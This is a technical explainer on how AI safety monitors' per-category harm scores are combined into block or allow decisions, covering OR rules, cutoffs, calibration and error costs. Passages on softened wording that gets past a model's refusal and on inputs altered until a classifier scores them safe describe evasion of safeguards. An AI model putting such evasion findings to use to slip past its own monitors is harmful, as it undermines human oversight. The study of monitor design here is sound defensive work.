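# Turning harm-category scores into one decision to block or allow

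## What a monitor reports and what the system must decide

Companies that offer AI systems to the public often run a second, smaller model alongside the main one to watch for harm. This monitor, which engineers also call a guard model or guardrail, is a classifier that judges whether a user's message or a model's reply is harmful. Many monitors return a separate score for each category of harm, such as violence, self-harm, or hate. The system around the monitor must then use these scores to decide whether to allow or block the message. Two developers who use the same monitor can end up blocking quite different messages because they turn its scores into decisions differently.

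A monitor's taxonomy is its list of harm categories and their definitions. If the taxonomy has K categories, the monitor returns K scores for each message, usually between 0 and 1. Each score measures the monitor's confidence that the message falls in that category. A combining rule takes the K scores and returns one decision, block or allow. Most combining rules use a cutoff, and a category score or combined score at or above it counts as a violation. If the cutoff for hate is 0.5, a hate score of 0.50 counts as a violation but 0.49 does not. Because the rule uses only the scores, it cannot account for anything they leave out, such as the fact that a character in a play is making the threat.

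A system can also use category scores for decisions other than blocking. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor with 14 category scores that mainly selects logged conversations for human review. A wrong decision there wastes a reviewer's time instead of turning a user away, but the arithmetic that turns scores into a decision is the same.

### A frame from a war film

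OpenAI's *Moderation*, the developer guide to the company's free moderation model, shows the complete output for one frame from a war film. The model scores the image in 13 categories. Violence gets 0.860, graphic violence gets 0.377, and the other eleven are all below 0.003. Each category also has a yes-or-no flag, which is "true" for violence and "false" for everything else, including graphic violence. A single top-level flag is also "true". OpenAI's *Moderations*, the technical reference for the same service, defines that flag as whether any category is flagged. This is an OR rule, so one category over its cutoff is enough to make the top-level flag "true".

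Whether to block the frame depends on the application. A film review site would want to show it, but a drawing app for small children probably would not. OpenAI leaves the decision to developers, telling them to treat the scores as "signals for your application's policy, not as an automatic blocking decision". It adds that even a model's refusal can trigger the flag if the refusal discusses the harmful content. The top-level flag applies OpenAI's own rule for combining the 13 scores. OpenAI offers it for a first pass, and developers can build a different rule from the same scores.

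The output does not include the cutoffs. This one frame shows only that 0.860 is enough to flag violence and 0.377 is not enough to flag graphic violence. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer wants to stop false alarms on pictures of skulls or revealing clothes. The developer asks whether to overrule any flag with a score under 50% or to set a cutoff for each category, with no tolerance for sexual content about minors and more for ordinary violence. A reply asks OpenAI to publish the cutoff with every result.

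### Categories that overlap and nest

Some of the 13 categories are subcategories of others. In OpenAI's definitions, self-harm covers content that promotes, encourages or depicts acts such as suicide or cutting, while self-harm/instructions covers content that encourages such acts or explains how to carry them out. A message that recommends a method belongs in both. Categories at the same level can overlap too. Ovalle and colleagues note that fraud and illegal activities often occur together. They call their 14 scores independent, meaning that the model scores each category separately and can flag several at once. The scores can still be statistically related, and a high score for fraud is a good reason to expect a high score for illegal activities.

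The scores for one message need not add up to 1, and a single sentence can raise two or three of them. A rule that adds the scores will count that sentence more than once.

A developer also should not assume that a parent category always scores higher than its subcategories. In the war-film output, threatening harassment scores 0.0022 and its parent category, harassment, scores 0.0012. Both scores are negligible, however, and both categories apply only to text, so an image gives the model little evidence for either.

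### Confidence, severity and calibration

A category score measures confidence that content belongs in the category. The war film's 0.860 is the monitor's confidence that the frame is violent, not a measure of how violent it is. The severity level is how bad the content would be, and either measure can be high while the other is low. Google's *Safety settings*, the guide to the filters on its Gemini models, compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first might be more likely to count as unsafe, though many people would find the second more severe. The filters in that guide block content based on probability. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes a version that reports both a probability score and a severity score.

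A monitor's scores work as probabilities only if the monitor is calibrated, meaning that its scores match real frequencies. For example, about 70% of the messages that a well-calibrated monitor scores 0.7 for hate are hateful. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), rescaling one guard model's scores with a single fitted constant reduced this error from 4.3% to 1.5%.

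*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) points out that a monitor can score harmful messages above harmless ones and still be poorly calibrated, meaning that its scores are poor estimates of the probability of harm. For example, if we halve every score from a calibrated monitor, the messages stay in the same order and halving the cutoff gives the same decisions, but a score of 0.35 now means a 70% chance of harm. This hardly matters with one category, but a rule that compares or adds scores from several categories assumes that 0.6 for violence and 0.6 for hate mean roughly the same thing. If only the hate scores are half what they should be, the rule will be more lenient about hate than anyone intended.

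In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), OpenAI said that the new model's scores better reflect the probability of a violation and would be more consistent across future models. Its current guide still warns that policies relying on the scores may need recalibration as OpenAI upgrades the model.

Some monitors give a developer almost nothing to adjust. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* tested a guard that reasons in writing before giving its verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were zero or one. Moving the cutoff between 0.2 and 0.8 therefore changes very few decisions.

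### Five invented messages

The rules are easier to follow with a small example. The four-category monitor below, the messages and their scores are all invented, because real outputs with known right answers are awkward to print.

| Message | Violence | Self-harm | Hate | Weapons | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a harmless fight scene in a novel | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 | Allow |
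| B: a request for help making a weapon | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.71 | Block |
| C: a threat touching several categories | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.10 | Block |
| D: an ordinary question | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 | Allow |
| E: a hateful post | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.01 | Block |

B, D and E are easy. A and C are harder because the fight scene's violence score is higher than any score the real threat receives. A person also had to decide what goes in the last column. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, the paper behind OpenAI's first moderation model, note that their taxonomy labels "I will kill you" as violence although the same words may be acceptable in fiction. By that labelling, a high violence score for A could be correct, and the mistake would be to block A because of it.

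### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a rule blocks A, B and E and allows C and D. A is harmless, so blocking it is a false refusal. The rule blocks one of the two harmless messages, so its false-positive rate is 50%. It blocks two of the three harmful messages, so its detection rate, which many papers call recall, is 67%. Together, these two rates are the rule's operating point. Moving a cutoff usually changes both.

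Precision is the share of blocked messages that are harmful, here two out of three. Meta's *Precision* defines it as the share of removed content that broke the rules. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one Facebook removal in eleven was a mistake. Both human reviewers and automated systems contribute to those figures. Precision does not count harmful content that the platform failed to remove.

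Precision also depends heavily on how common harm is. Only 0.04% of the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled included self-harm. At that rate, a million messages would include 400 harmful ones. A monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would catch 360 of them, but it would also block 1% of the other 999,600, or close to 10,000 harmless messages, so its precision would be about 3.5%. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) warn in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that when the target class is rare, plots based on the false-positive rate can make a classifier look more reliable than it is.

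F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, which is twice their product divided by their sum. For the rule that blocks A, B and E, it is 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a monitor has a high F1 only if both are high. But F1, like precision, depends on how common harm is. The self-harm monitor just described has an F1 of about 0.07 on the million messages. At the same cutoff and with the same two rates, it would have an F1 of about 0.94 on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages.

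F1 also describes only one operating point. In the tests by Ovalle and colleagues, Iris Content Guard and a general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had almost the same F1 on user requests, 88.8% and 88.5%. When each was allowed to flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%.

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, does not require choosing a cutoff. It is computed by lowering the cutoff from the highest score, plotting precision against detection rate at each step, and measuring the area under the curve. If a monitor ranks four messages as harmful, harmless, harmful, harmless, from highest score to lowest, precision is 1 when the cutoff includes only the first message and 2/3 when it includes the first three. The usual estimate of the area is the average of these two values, 0.83, while a perfect ranking gives 1.

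OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists an AUPRC for every category, from an evaluation on text at the model's release in 2024. The values include 0.875 for violence, 0.841 for self-harm, and 0.673 for self-harm/instructions. Each AUPRC measures how well one category's score ranks messages. It does not measure how often the single top-level flag is right, which also depends on the cutoffs and on the rule that combines the categories.

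### The price of each error

A combining rule can err by blocking a harmless message or allowing a harmful one. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) shows both errors on real items, using language models that had to either flag or not flag each one. Llama-3.1-8B flagged a sentence about how hard and how freeing it was to come out to one's parents. OLMo-2-7B did not flag the statement that disabled children "should not be allowed in public schools", which contains no slur. Each error fit the model's overall tendency. Averaged over seven benchmarks, Llama flagged 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo flagged 10% and missed 54%.

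These verdicts involve no category scores, but anyone who sets a cutoff faces the same tradeoff. Raising the cutoff reduces false refusals but lets more harm through. When Meta decided to require much higher confidence before its filters removed a post, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the change "a tradeoff" and said Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

Hu scores a monitor as R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss, where lower is better. FA is the false-positive rate, Miss is the share of harmful messages that get through, π is the share of all messages that are harmful, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false refusal. Gemma-2-9B flags 27% of benign items and misses 7.5% of harmful ones. If 5% of messages are harmful and the two errors count equally, OLMo does better than Gemma, with an R of 0.12 against 0.26. If half of all messages are harmful and a miss counts ten times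 as much as a false refusal, Gemma does better with the same error rates, with an R of 0.51 against OLMo's 2.75.

In the first of those two cases, running no monitor gives an FA of 0, a Miss of 1 and a cost of 0.05, which is lower than the cost with either model. At that share of harmful messages, OLMo is worth running only if a miss is at least a little more than four times as bad as a false refusal. Anyone who runs such a monitor on mostly harmless traffic is in effect making an assumption about λ.

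A labelled sample of real traffic gives an estimate of π and of both error rates, and a rule that does worse than another on both errors can be rejected whatever λ is. The choice among the remaining rules depends on λ, which is a judgement about how much turning away a novelist and missing a threat each matter to the people concerned. *FlexGuard* (2026) makes this explicit by suggesting cutoffs of 20, 40 and 60 on the same 0-to-100 risk score for strict, moderate and loose deployments. Google lets developers set most of the Gemini filters category by category, and suggests that someone writing video game dialogue may want to allow more content that it rates as dangerous. It always blocks content that endangers children, and developers can't change that.

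## Blocking when any category fires

A category fires when its score reaches its cutoff. The OR rule blocks a message if any category fires and otherwise allows it. For K categories with scores s₁ to s_K and cutoffs t₁ to t_K, the rule blocks when sᵢ ≥ tᵢ for at least one i.

If all the categories share one cutoff, such as 0.5, blocking when any score reaches it is the same as blocking when the highest score does. If the highest score is below the cutoff, all the others are too.

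The highest scores of the five invented messages are 0.62 for A, 0.71 for B, 0.42 for C, 0.10 for D and 0.90 for E. With a shared cutoff of 0.5, the rule blocks A, B and E, so it makes two mistakes: it blocks the harmless fight scene (A) and allows the threat (C). Raising the cutoff to 0.65 allows A and still blocks B and E, while lowering it to 0.40 blocks C along with A, B and E. No shared cutoff corrects both mistakes, because A's highest score is above C's, so any cutoff low enough to block C also blocks A.

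When categories have separate cutoffs, the highest score alone no longer determines the decision, but the largest ratio of score to cutoff does. A category fires exactly when its ratio is at least 1, so the rule blocks a message when its largest ratio is at least 1. Suppose the cutoff for violence is 0.8 and the other three stay at 0.5. A's largest ratio is 0.62/0.8, or 0.78, so the rule allows the fight scene. C's highest score is for violence, but its largest ratio is for self-harm, at 0.40/0.5, or 0.80, so the rule allows it too. The rule still blocks B and E, whose largest ratios are 1.42 and 1.80.

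The largest ratio also lets a developer adjust the whole monitor's strictness with one threshold. Blocking at a ratio of 0.9 instead of 1 has the same effect as lowering every category's cutoff by 10%.

### Systems that work this way

Like OpenAI's top-level flag, Iris Content Guard's default decision is an OR across categories. It flags a message when any of its 14 scores is at least 0.5. Google Cloud documents the same kind of rule for Model Armor, which screens prompts and replies. Model Armor has four filters for harmful content: sexually explicit material, hate speech, harassment and dangerous content. It reports an overall match if at least one filter's confidence level reaches the level the developer set.

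The default safety policies that Microsoft describes for its Azure OpenAI service block a request, rather than only reporting a match, if content exceeds the threshold for any risk category. The service then returns an error that names the category. For hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, the thresholds apply to severity levels instead of confidence scores, and the default threshold is "medium".

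Azure's defaults also apply an OR beyond a single list of harm categories. For text models, Microsoft lists five checks on the user's prompt: the four harm categories and a detector for attempts to override the model's instructions. The four harm checks run again on the model's reply, along with two detectors for protected text and code. An exchange goes through untouched only if it passes all 11 checks.

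### How false refusals accumulate

Suppose category k flags a share aₖ of harmless messages. The OR rule's false-positive rate is at least the largest of these shares, because the rule blocks everything the category with that share flags. It is at most their sum, because the sum counts every wrongly blocked message at least once, and counts a message flagged by three categories three times.

Where the total falls between these limits depends on how often the categories make mistakes on the same messages. If their mistakes are independent, a harmless message gets past category k with probability 1 − aₖ, and past all of them with the product of those probabilities. The total false-positive rate is one minus that product. When every category has the same rate a, it is

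1 − (1 − a)^K.

If each of 14 categories wrongly fires on 1% of harmless messages, and their errors are independent, the system will block 13.1% of harmless messages (1 − 0.99^14). That share would be 1% if the categories all made their mistakes on the same messages, and 14% if no two ever did. A developer who tested the categories one at a time would see a reassuring 1% for each and could miss the much higher combined rate. With independent errors at 5% each, the system would block 51% of harmless messages.

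The formula can also be solved for the rate allowed in each category. To keep the total at 5% with 14 independent categories, each can flag at most 1 − 0.95^(1/14) of harmless messages, or about 0.37%. Statisticians call this the Šidák correction and use it when running many tests at once. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) points out that it controls the total when the detectors are independent, while the simpler Bonferroni correction works under any dependence. Bonferroni divides the total by the number of categories, which here gives 0.36%, so a developer loses almost nothing by using the safer correction.

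When one category flags far more harmless messages than the others, improvements should focus on that category. If 13 categories each flag 0.1% of harmless messages and one flags 8%, the system blocks between 8% and 9.3% of harmless messages. Eliminating every false positive from the 13 better categories would lower that rate by at most 1.3 percentage points.

### When the mistakes overlap

In practice the categories' mistakes are not independent. A harmless news report about a stabbing might trigger violence, weapons and self-harm together, but this produces only one wrongful block. The more the mistakes overlap, the closer the overall rate of wrongful blocks comes to the highest rate for any single category.

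*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured this overlap between whole monitors. Karne set each of seven monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real chat logs, then combined them with an OR rule in all 21 possible pairs. A pair's false-positive rate would have been 1% with complete overlap and 2% with none. The measured rates ranged from 1.5% to 1.9%.

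If their mistakes had been independent, two monitors would have shared only about one false alarm in the 10,000 prompts, since 1% of 1% is 0.01%. The measured rates imply that they shared roughly 10 to 50 of the hundred or so false alarms each produced. Despite this strong correlation, adding the second monitor still raised the false-positive rate by at least half. Rare false alarms can coincide far more often than chance predicts and still mostly fall on different messages.

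These were separate monitors for harm in general, so the figures may not carry over to categories within one monitor. Categories cover different subjects, which should reduce the overlap, but they also share a model and training data, which should increase it. Instead of guessing the overlap, a developer can run the complete rule on a sample of harmless traffic and count the messages it blocks.

### What one more category costs

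If the existing cutoffs don't change, adding a category can only increase what the system blocks, so neither the detection rate nor the false-positive rate can fall. The new false refusals are the harmless messages that only the new category flags. A fifteenth independent category with a 1% false-positive rate would raise the combined rate from 13.1% to 14.0%. A subcategory that fires only when its parent does, as graphic violence might with violence, would add no false refusals and catch no additional harm.

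Alternatively, the developer can hold the overall false-positive rate steady by making every category harder to trigger. For a 5% total, going from 14 to 15 categories lowers each one's allowed false-positive rate from 0.37% to 0.34%. The older categories then miss some harmful messages they used to catch.

Karne's results for pairs of monitors show that the added false positives can cancel the whole benefit of combining them. The test set was 344 harmful requests that the language model Gemma-4-31B refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. The best single monitor missed 153 of them. With each monitor kept at its own 1% cutoff, the best pair missed only 108, but it flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. One of its two members missed 116 by itself when allowed the same 1.8%, so most of the pair's apparent gain came from allowing more false positives.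 When Karne tightened the cutoffs so that each pair flagged at most 1% of harmless prompts, the best pair missed 163. All seven monitors together missed 184 at the same rate.

Leong found a similar limit when detecting attacks. The test used 49 inputs that an attack had altered until one classifier scored them as safe. Up to three other classifiers served as alarms, and each went off when its score differed sharply from the fooled classifier's. The best single alarm caught 46 of the 49 inputs, the best pair caught 48, and all three together also caught 48. Leong had set each alarm's threshold at a level that about 5% of clean inputs would exceed, so the third alarm could add only false alarms in this test.

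A new category is more useful when it covers a harm that the others do not. Without the weapons category, the highest score for the request for help making a weapon (B) would be 0.05. The ordinary question (D) scores 0.10 for violence, so any shared cutoff on the remaining three categories that caught B would also block D.

### One category against any of five

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, directly measured what the OR rule adds. Baszta is a monitor for Polish text with five categories: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. On two test sets, they judged messages first by the hate score alone and then by whether any of the five categories fired. The model, messages and cutoffs stayed the same, so any difference comes from the combining rule.

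| Test set | False-positive rate, hate alone | False-positive rate, any of five | F1, hate alone | F1, any of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck-PL (3,815 messages) | 33.4% | 57.8% | 0.644 | 0.710 |
| KLEJ CBD (851 messages) | 10.2% | 10.9% | 0.671 | 0.669 |

The other four categories added 24 percentage points to the false-positive rate on HateCheck-PL, but less than one on KLEJ CBD, which tests for cyberbullying. HateCheck-PL consists of test cases for hate speech, including many harmless ones that resemble hate speech, such as a reply that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it.

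Profanity explains part of the difference. HateCheck-PL includes cases that contain swearing but no hate. Baszta's hate score correctly stays below its cutoff on 93% of them, but at least one category fires on 96%. This is due to the vulgarity category, which Baszta defines to include crude language that isn't aimed at anyone. Both scores are right by their own definitions, but the test set labels these messages as non-hateful, so every one that the OR rule flags counts as a false positive.

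Górski and colleagues take the profanity result as a sign that the categories are working as intended, which is true of the individual scores. But the OR rule discards the distinction between categories. Better scores would not help, because a more accurate vulgarity score would fire on even more of these messages. If an application permits swearing, its developer has to leave vulgarity out of the blocking rule, although the system can still record the score.

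Swearing is only one of several kinds of harmless case in HateCheck-PL, so it may not account for the whole increase. On KLEJ CBD, the other four categories rarely fire on a harmless message that the hate score has not already flagged. The share of harmless messages blocked therefore stays close to the rate for hate alone, which is its lower limit.

The OR rule's higher F1 on HateCheck-PL is a poor reason to choose it for ordinary traffic. The hate score alone catches 54% of the hateful cases, and the published figures imply that the OR rule catches about 68%. They also imply that about 70% of all the cases are hateful, so a monitor that flagged every message would have an F1 of about 0.83, higher than either rule. If only 5% of messages were hateful and the error rates stayed the same, the hate score alone would have the higher F1, at about 0.14 compared with 0.11 for the OR rule.

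The false-positive rate can depend heavily on the traffic, as a third test set shows. BAN-PL contains posts from the Polish social media site Wykop.pl, and its neutral class consists of posts that moderators did not ban. Under the OR rule, Baszta flags 85.5% of these neutral posts, compared with 5.5% of plainly safe text at the same cutoffs. The 5.5% figure is probably favourable because the safe text comes from the same collection of sources as Baszta's training data, but that is very unlikely to explain a gap of 80 points.

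The neutral posts are full of swearing and insults, and both the vulgarity and hate categories fire on them. Górski and colleagues conclude that a monitor trained to detect harmful language is poorly suited to predicting whether a moderator would remove a post. The OR rule does not explain the whole result, because Sójka, another Polish monitor with the same five categories, flags 23.0% of the same neutral posts under the same rule. Still, a forum owner who had measured Baszta only on safe text would expect it to flag about one harmless post in 18, but it could flag six in seven.

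The 5.5% is the combined rate for five categories, whose separate rates must average at least 1.1%. It also depends on all five having sensible cutoffs. When Górski and colleagues tried another set of cutoffs, the crime category flagged every safe message, so the false-positive rate was 100% regardless of how the other four performed.

### Why developers use the rule

Despite these drawbacks, the OR rule is easy to build and check. It needs only one cutoff per category, so developers don't have to choose weights or collect examples of how categories combine. Anyone with the scores and cutoffs can reproduce a decision by hand. If a developer lowers the cutoff for hate, the system may block more messages, but it will still block every message that exceeds the cutoff in another category.

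The rule also fits how most usage policies work. A hateful post breaks a ban on hate whether or not it also mentions weapons. If every category matches something the application prohibits, and every category judgement is correct, the OR rule gives the right answer. It had trouble on HateCheck-PL because the test prohibited only hate, while the rule also enforced four other bans.

Because a particular category triggers each block, the system can report which one, as Microsoft's error message does. An application can then answer a self-harm message with crisis line details and a weapons request with a plain refusal. If users complain about false refusals, the developer can see which category is causing them.

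The category that fires is not always the one a person would have chosen. At the 5% false-positive limit, Iris Content Guard's detection rate on requests was 78.6% when Ovalle and colleagues counted a catch by any of the 14 scores, and 75.3% when they counted only the score for each request's labelled category. Other categories caught 48 requests that the labelled category missed. The system would have blocked those requests correctly but given a doubtful reason.

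The OR rule also prevents low scores from cancelling a high one. The hateful post, E, scores 0.90 for hate and near zero in the other three categories, so its average score is 0.24. Adding unrelated categories would lower the average further, but the OR rule would still block E.

The same feature explains why C gets through. Its scores for violence, self-harm and hate are 0.42, 0.40 and 0.38, all a little below the cutoff of 0.5. The OR rule treats C the same as a message that scored 0.42 for violence and zero for everything else.

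## Setting a separate cutoff for each category

With one shared cutoff, a score of 0.5 has the same consequence in every category. That is fair only if the categories' scores are calibrated alike, their classifiers are about equally good, and their mistakes are equally serious, but a developer shouldn't assume that any of these conditions holds.

### Unequal scores and unequal classifiers

Górski and colleagues ran an early version of Baszta on Gadzi Język, a set of 520 Polish prompts, nearly all of them requests for help with a crime. On the prompts that belonged to each category, the average score was 0.55 for hate, 0.27 for self-harm and 0.21 for sexual content. With an average of 0.21, at most 7 of the 18 sexual prompts can have reached 0.5, so a shared cutoff of 0.5 misses most of them. Yet Baszta separated sexual prompts from the rest more reliably than it did hateful ones. A randomly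 chosen sexual prompt outscored a randomly chosen non-sexual one 93% of the time, compared with 86% for hate.

Average F1 across the five categories was 0.178 with a cutoff of 0.5 for all of them and 0.603 with a separate cutoff for each. The 0.603 figure is a best case, because Górski and colleagues chose those cutoffs on the same prompts they tested on.

Classifiers also differ in how well they rank, as the AUPRC figures in OpenAI's June 2026 developer document show.

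| Category | AUPRC | Subcategories | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.950 | Minors | 0.872 |
| Violence | 0.875 | Graphic | 0.822 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 | Intent; instructions | 0.826; 0.673 |
| Harassment | 0.832 | Threatening | 0.637 |
| Hate | 0.790 | Threatening | 0.711 |
| Illicit | 0.747 | Violent | 0.725 |

Changing the cutoff doesn't improve how well a model ranks harmful messages above harmless ones. For threatening harassment, where that ranking is weak (0.637), a developer can only choose between missing more threats and blocking more harmless messages.

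These figures come from the 2024 evaluation. AUPRC also depends on how common a category is in the test set, because precision does. Every subcategory in the table has a lower AUPRC than its parent, and subcategories are usually rarer, so rarity may explain part of the gap. The document gives no counts by category, so a reader can't tell how much.

### Cutoffs from costs

Even two perfectly calibrated categories of equal quality can need different cutoffs, because some misses are worse than others. Suppose a missed violation in category c costs h, a false refusal costs r, and correct decisions cost nothing. If a message violates the category with probability p, blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × r, and allowing it has an expected cost of p × h. Blocking is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

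(1 − p) × r ≤ p × h, which rearranges to p ≥ r / (r + h).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general version in which correct decisions can have costs too. The cutoff depends only on the ratio of the costs. If λ is h divided by r, as in Hu's cost formula, the cutoff is 1 / (1 + λ).

For crude insults, the mild category, suppose a miss is half as bad as a false refusal. Then r = 1 and h = 0.5, so the cutoff is 1/1.5, or 0.67. If missing weapons instructions is 19 times as bad as a false refusal, the cutoff is 1/20, or 0.05. Now suppose each category has 100 messages, each with a 20% chance of being a violation. Blocking all 100 causes about 80 false refusals in either category. Allowing them all does about as much harm as 10 false refusals for insults and 380 for weapons instructions. The right decision is to allow the messages in the insult category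 and block those in the weapons category, although most of the blocked messages are harmless. Elkan gives a similar example from banking, where declining a large card payment can be rational even when the payment is probably legitimate.

The harm from a false refusal can also vary by category. Turning away someone who writes about suicidal thoughts may do more damage than turning away a novelist. That would be a reason to raise the self-harm cutoff again, even though missing a real violation in that category is also very harmful.

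The formula has no term for how common harm is, because a calibrated probability already takes that into account. But a monitor calibrated on one mix of messages is not calibrated on another. Elkan shows how to convert a probability from one mix to another, assuming that the share of violations changes but violations and harmless messages each look the same as before. If a monitor was calibrated on a set that was half violations, a score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. In traffic where 1% of messages are violations, those odds shrink by a factor of 99, which gives a probability of about 8%. That is far below the insult cutoff and only a little above the weapons cutoff.

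The formula also treats each category separately, so it ignores the possibility that several moderate risks add up to a serious one. Rules that sum the scores are meant to account for this.

### Dividing a false-positive budget

Many developers would struggle to choose a value for h. They may find it easier to decide what share of harmless messages they are willing to block, and set the cutoff from that. For a single score, this takes only a sample of harmless messages. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) sets the cutoff at the lowest score that at most 1% of the harmless sample reaches. With 10,000 harmless messages and no ties, that is the 100th-highest score.

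With several categories, the false-positive budget has to cover the whole decision, because false positives accumulate under the OR rule. In a payment-fraud example from *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026), seven detectors were each fitted to flag 10% of clean traffic. Together they sent 47% of it to review, compared with the 52% expected if their errors were independent. Srivastava and Paul instead fit the budget to one combined score. Ovalle and colleagues do the same, applying their 5% limit to the highest of Iris Content Guard's 14 scores.

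A developer who wants separate cutoffs can split the budget among the categories. For example, a 5% budget might be split into 2.5% for weapons, 1.5% for self-harm, 0.75% for hate and 0.25% for violence. If the categories overlap, part of the 5% goes unused, and the developer can redistribute it among them.

Splitting the allowed false refusals equally among categories is rarely best. Suppose that tightening the hate cutoff enough to block ten more harmless messages would catch one more hateful post, while doing the same with the weapons cutoff would catch three more weapons requests. Allowing more false refusals for weapons and fewer for hate then prevents more harm with the same total number of false refusals. This shift stops helping once blocking one more harmless message would reduce harm by the same amount in every category.

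With calibrated scores, the cost-based cutoffs meet that condition. At the cutoff, p × h = (1 − p) × r, so in every category, blocking messages there prevents harm worth r for each harmless message blocked. A developer therefore only needs to decide how bad the categories are relative to one another, and can then raise or lower r until the complete rule meets the budget. This doesn't account for messages flagged in two categories at once.

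### Searching on labelled data

If a monitor ranks messages well but its scores are poor estimates of probability, Elkan recommends finding the cutoff by experiment. The documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, gives a lending example in which accepting a bad borrower costs five times as much as rejecting a good one. Under the formula, the lender would reject anyone with at least a one-in-six chance of defaulting. The library's tool instead tries different cutoffs on the data and keeps the one with the lowest total cost.

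*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) compares three ways to pick a cutoff when the operator limits the share of accepted material that may be harmful. The first treats each score as the probability of harm, so a 5% limit means a cutoff of 0.05. The second picks the cutoff with the fewest false positives among those that met the limit on labelled data. The third, the most cautious, adds a statistical margin because a cutoff that just met the limit on one sample may exceed it on the next.

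When categories share one decision, the best cutoff for each depends on the others. Trying every combination quickly becomes impractical, since 13 categories with 20 candidate cutoffs each have 20^13 combinations. *DRAGON* (2026), which sorts software repositories by topic, uses coordinate descent instead. The search starts from default cutoffs, tries new values for one category while holding the others fixed, keeps the best, and moves to the next category. It stops when a full pass through the categories brings little improvement.

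Under an OR rule, this method can miss improvements that require raising two cutoffs together. If a harmless news report exceeds the cutoffs for both violence and weapons, raising either one alone leaves the report blocked. Neither change improves the result by itself, although raising both would fix the mistake.

### Four cutoffs for the five messages

Suppose the developer of the invented monitor sets cutoffs of 0.7 for violence, 0.5 for self-harm, 0.6 for hate and 0.3 for weapons. The fight scene, A, now passes because it scores 0.62 for violence. The rule still blocks the weapons request, B, which scores 0.71 against a cutoff of 0.3, and the hateful post, E, which scores 0.90 against 0.6. D passes easily. The threat, C, also passes, because its scores of 0.42, 0.40, 0.38 and 0.10 are all below their cutoffs. Letting C through is the rule's only mistake, compared with two under a shared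 cutoff of 0.5.

If these scores were calibrated, a weapons cutoff of 0.3 would imply that missing a weapons request is only 2.3 times as bad as a false refusal, which few developers would accept. Lowering the weapons cutoff to 0.05, as in the cost example, would also catch C, as would setting the self-harm cutoff to 0.40. Either change would give the right answer on all five messages, but would be tuned to a single example.

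Near misses like C occur in practice. The social network Bluesky has an automated moderator with hard-coded cutoffs for the scores of separate image classifiers. According to *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), some harmful posts fall just short of a cutoff and get the same treatment as posts that score 0.10. Others score close to 1 on classifiers that have no rule.

### What happened when the data had no safe text

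Górski and colleagues fitted cutoffs for the final version of Baszta twice, on different data. The first time, they used part of Gadzi Język and chose the cutoff that gave each category its highest F1. Of the set's 520 prompts, 505 count as crime and none are safe.

They also applied temperature scaling to each category. Temperature scaling divides the monitor's raw output, before it is converted to a score between 0 and 1, by a constant fitted on labelled data. A constant above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5 and one below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1, but the messages keep the same ranking.

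The fit gave crime a temperature of 4.3 and a cutoff of 0.025. A typical safe message had a crime score of about 0.04 before scaling and about 0.3 after, both above the cutoff. A message would have needed an original score below about one in seven million to pass as safe, so Baszta flagged every safe message as crime.

On Gadzi Język, flagging all 520 prompts as crime looked like success because it gives an F1 of 0.985 for that category, and nothing in the set penalises flagging everything.

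Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, explain why F1 is a risky target even on better data. They prove that, for calibrated scores, the cutoff that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1. A category whose best F1 is 0.8 gets a cutoff of 0.4, and one whose best F1 is 0.2 gets a cutoff of 0.1. Under the cost formula, the 0.4 cutoff implies that a miss is 1.5 times as bad as a false refusal, and the 0.1 cutoff implies that it is nine times as bad. The only reason for the difference is that the second category has a worse classifier. If a classifier carries no information, flagging everything maximizes F1. When Lipton and colleagues tuned a tagger for biomedical articles this way, it gave the tag "Platypus" to more than a third of the test documents.

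An average over thousands of tags can hide a few like that. Under an OR rule, a single such category ruins the whole monitor.

For the second fit, Górski and colleagues chose the temperatures and cutoffs using about half of a balanced set of 4,522 messages, 1,741 of them safe. Crime now had a temperature of 0.65 and a cutoff of 0.20, equivalent to an unscaled score of 0.29. Baszta's 5.5% false-positive rate on safe text comes from the settings chosen in this fit. The average F1 over the categories rose from 0.742 to 0.952 on the other half of the set, but fell from 0.700 to 0.496 on Gadzi Język.

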